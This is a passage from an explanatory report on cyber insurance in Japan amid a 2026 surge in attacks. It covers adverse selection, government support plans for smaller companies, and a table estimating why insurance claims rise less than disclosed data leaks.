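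Some new customers may already have an intruder in their systems without knowing it. Sompo Japan's policy covers certain response costs when a suspected attack is discovered during the policy period, so the insurer might have to pay to investigate a break-in that happened before the policy began. If the company didn't know about the break-in, this wouldn't be adverse selection, but the insurer's costs would be the same.

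Insurers could test for adverse selection by comparing customers who bought cover after October with similar companies that were already insured. If the new customers made more claims per policy, particularly in their first few months, the cause could be either adverse selection or undiscovered intrusions. Checking when each intrusion began would help insurers distinguish between the two causes.

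### Government measures for smaller companies

On 9 October the ruling Liberal Democratic Party held an emergency meeting on cybersecurity and called for a government task force. Its proposals would encourage companies to use AI in their defences and ask regulators to help small and medium-sized businesses detect attacks, according to ITPro. The party had not formally submitted the plan to the prime minister's office when ITPro reported on it. There appears to have been no announcement since then that the party has submitted the plan or that the government has adopted it.

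The economy ministry has a more developed plan that predates the surge. Under a rating scheme described in the ministry's slides, a company could ask a supplier to earn a certain number of security stars and then check that it had. The ministry expects to introduce the three- and four-star levels around the end of fiscal 2026 (about March 2027). It is also preparing a new version of its "Cybersecurity Otasuketai" (helper team) service to help small companies earn stars cheaply.

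Both plans could make insurance easier to buy, though neither would pay for it. A small company could use its star rating as evidence of its safeguards, if insurers accepted it. Help with detecting attacks would be useful even to companies that never buy a policy.

Other official work on insurance has focused on larger companies. A study group run by the economy ministry and the FSA called risk management important for companies of every size, but its report deals mainly with those operating both in Japan and abroad, partly because they have particular trouble getting cover.

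### What the claims figures miss

Few small companies have cyber insurance, so the insurers' figures mainly reflect what happens to larger ones. The table estimates the effect using the MM Research Institute data in *Surging Cyberattacks Target Data of Smaller Japanese Companies*. It assumes that 8.8% of victims with 300 or fewer employees and half of larger victims had insurance in both years.

| January to September | 2025 | 2026 | Increase |
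|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks at smaller companies | About 100 | 195 | Nearly double |
| Leaks at larger companies | About 204 | 259 | About 27% |
| All leaks | 304 | 454 | 49% |
| Estimated leaks at insured companies | About 111 | About 147 | About 32% |

On these assumptions, smaller companies accounted for 43% of all leaks in 2026 but only about 12% of leaks at insured companies. Total leaks rose by about half, but leaks that could lead to a claim rose by about a third. If attacks on smaller companies again grew fastest in October, those companies' low rate of coverage would help explain why claims rose less than disclosed leaks.

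Uninsured companies pay for their own breaches, so total insurance payouts will understate what the attacks cost Japanese business. Other companies' insurers may also bear some of these losses. Contractors, cloud services and other outside parties were involved in 36% of the leaks from January to September. If a small contractor with no insurance and little money causes a leak, its client's insurer may be unable to recover its payout from the contractor.

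Wider coverage would make later claims figures harder to compare with October's, unless insurers published claims per policy, preferably by size of company.
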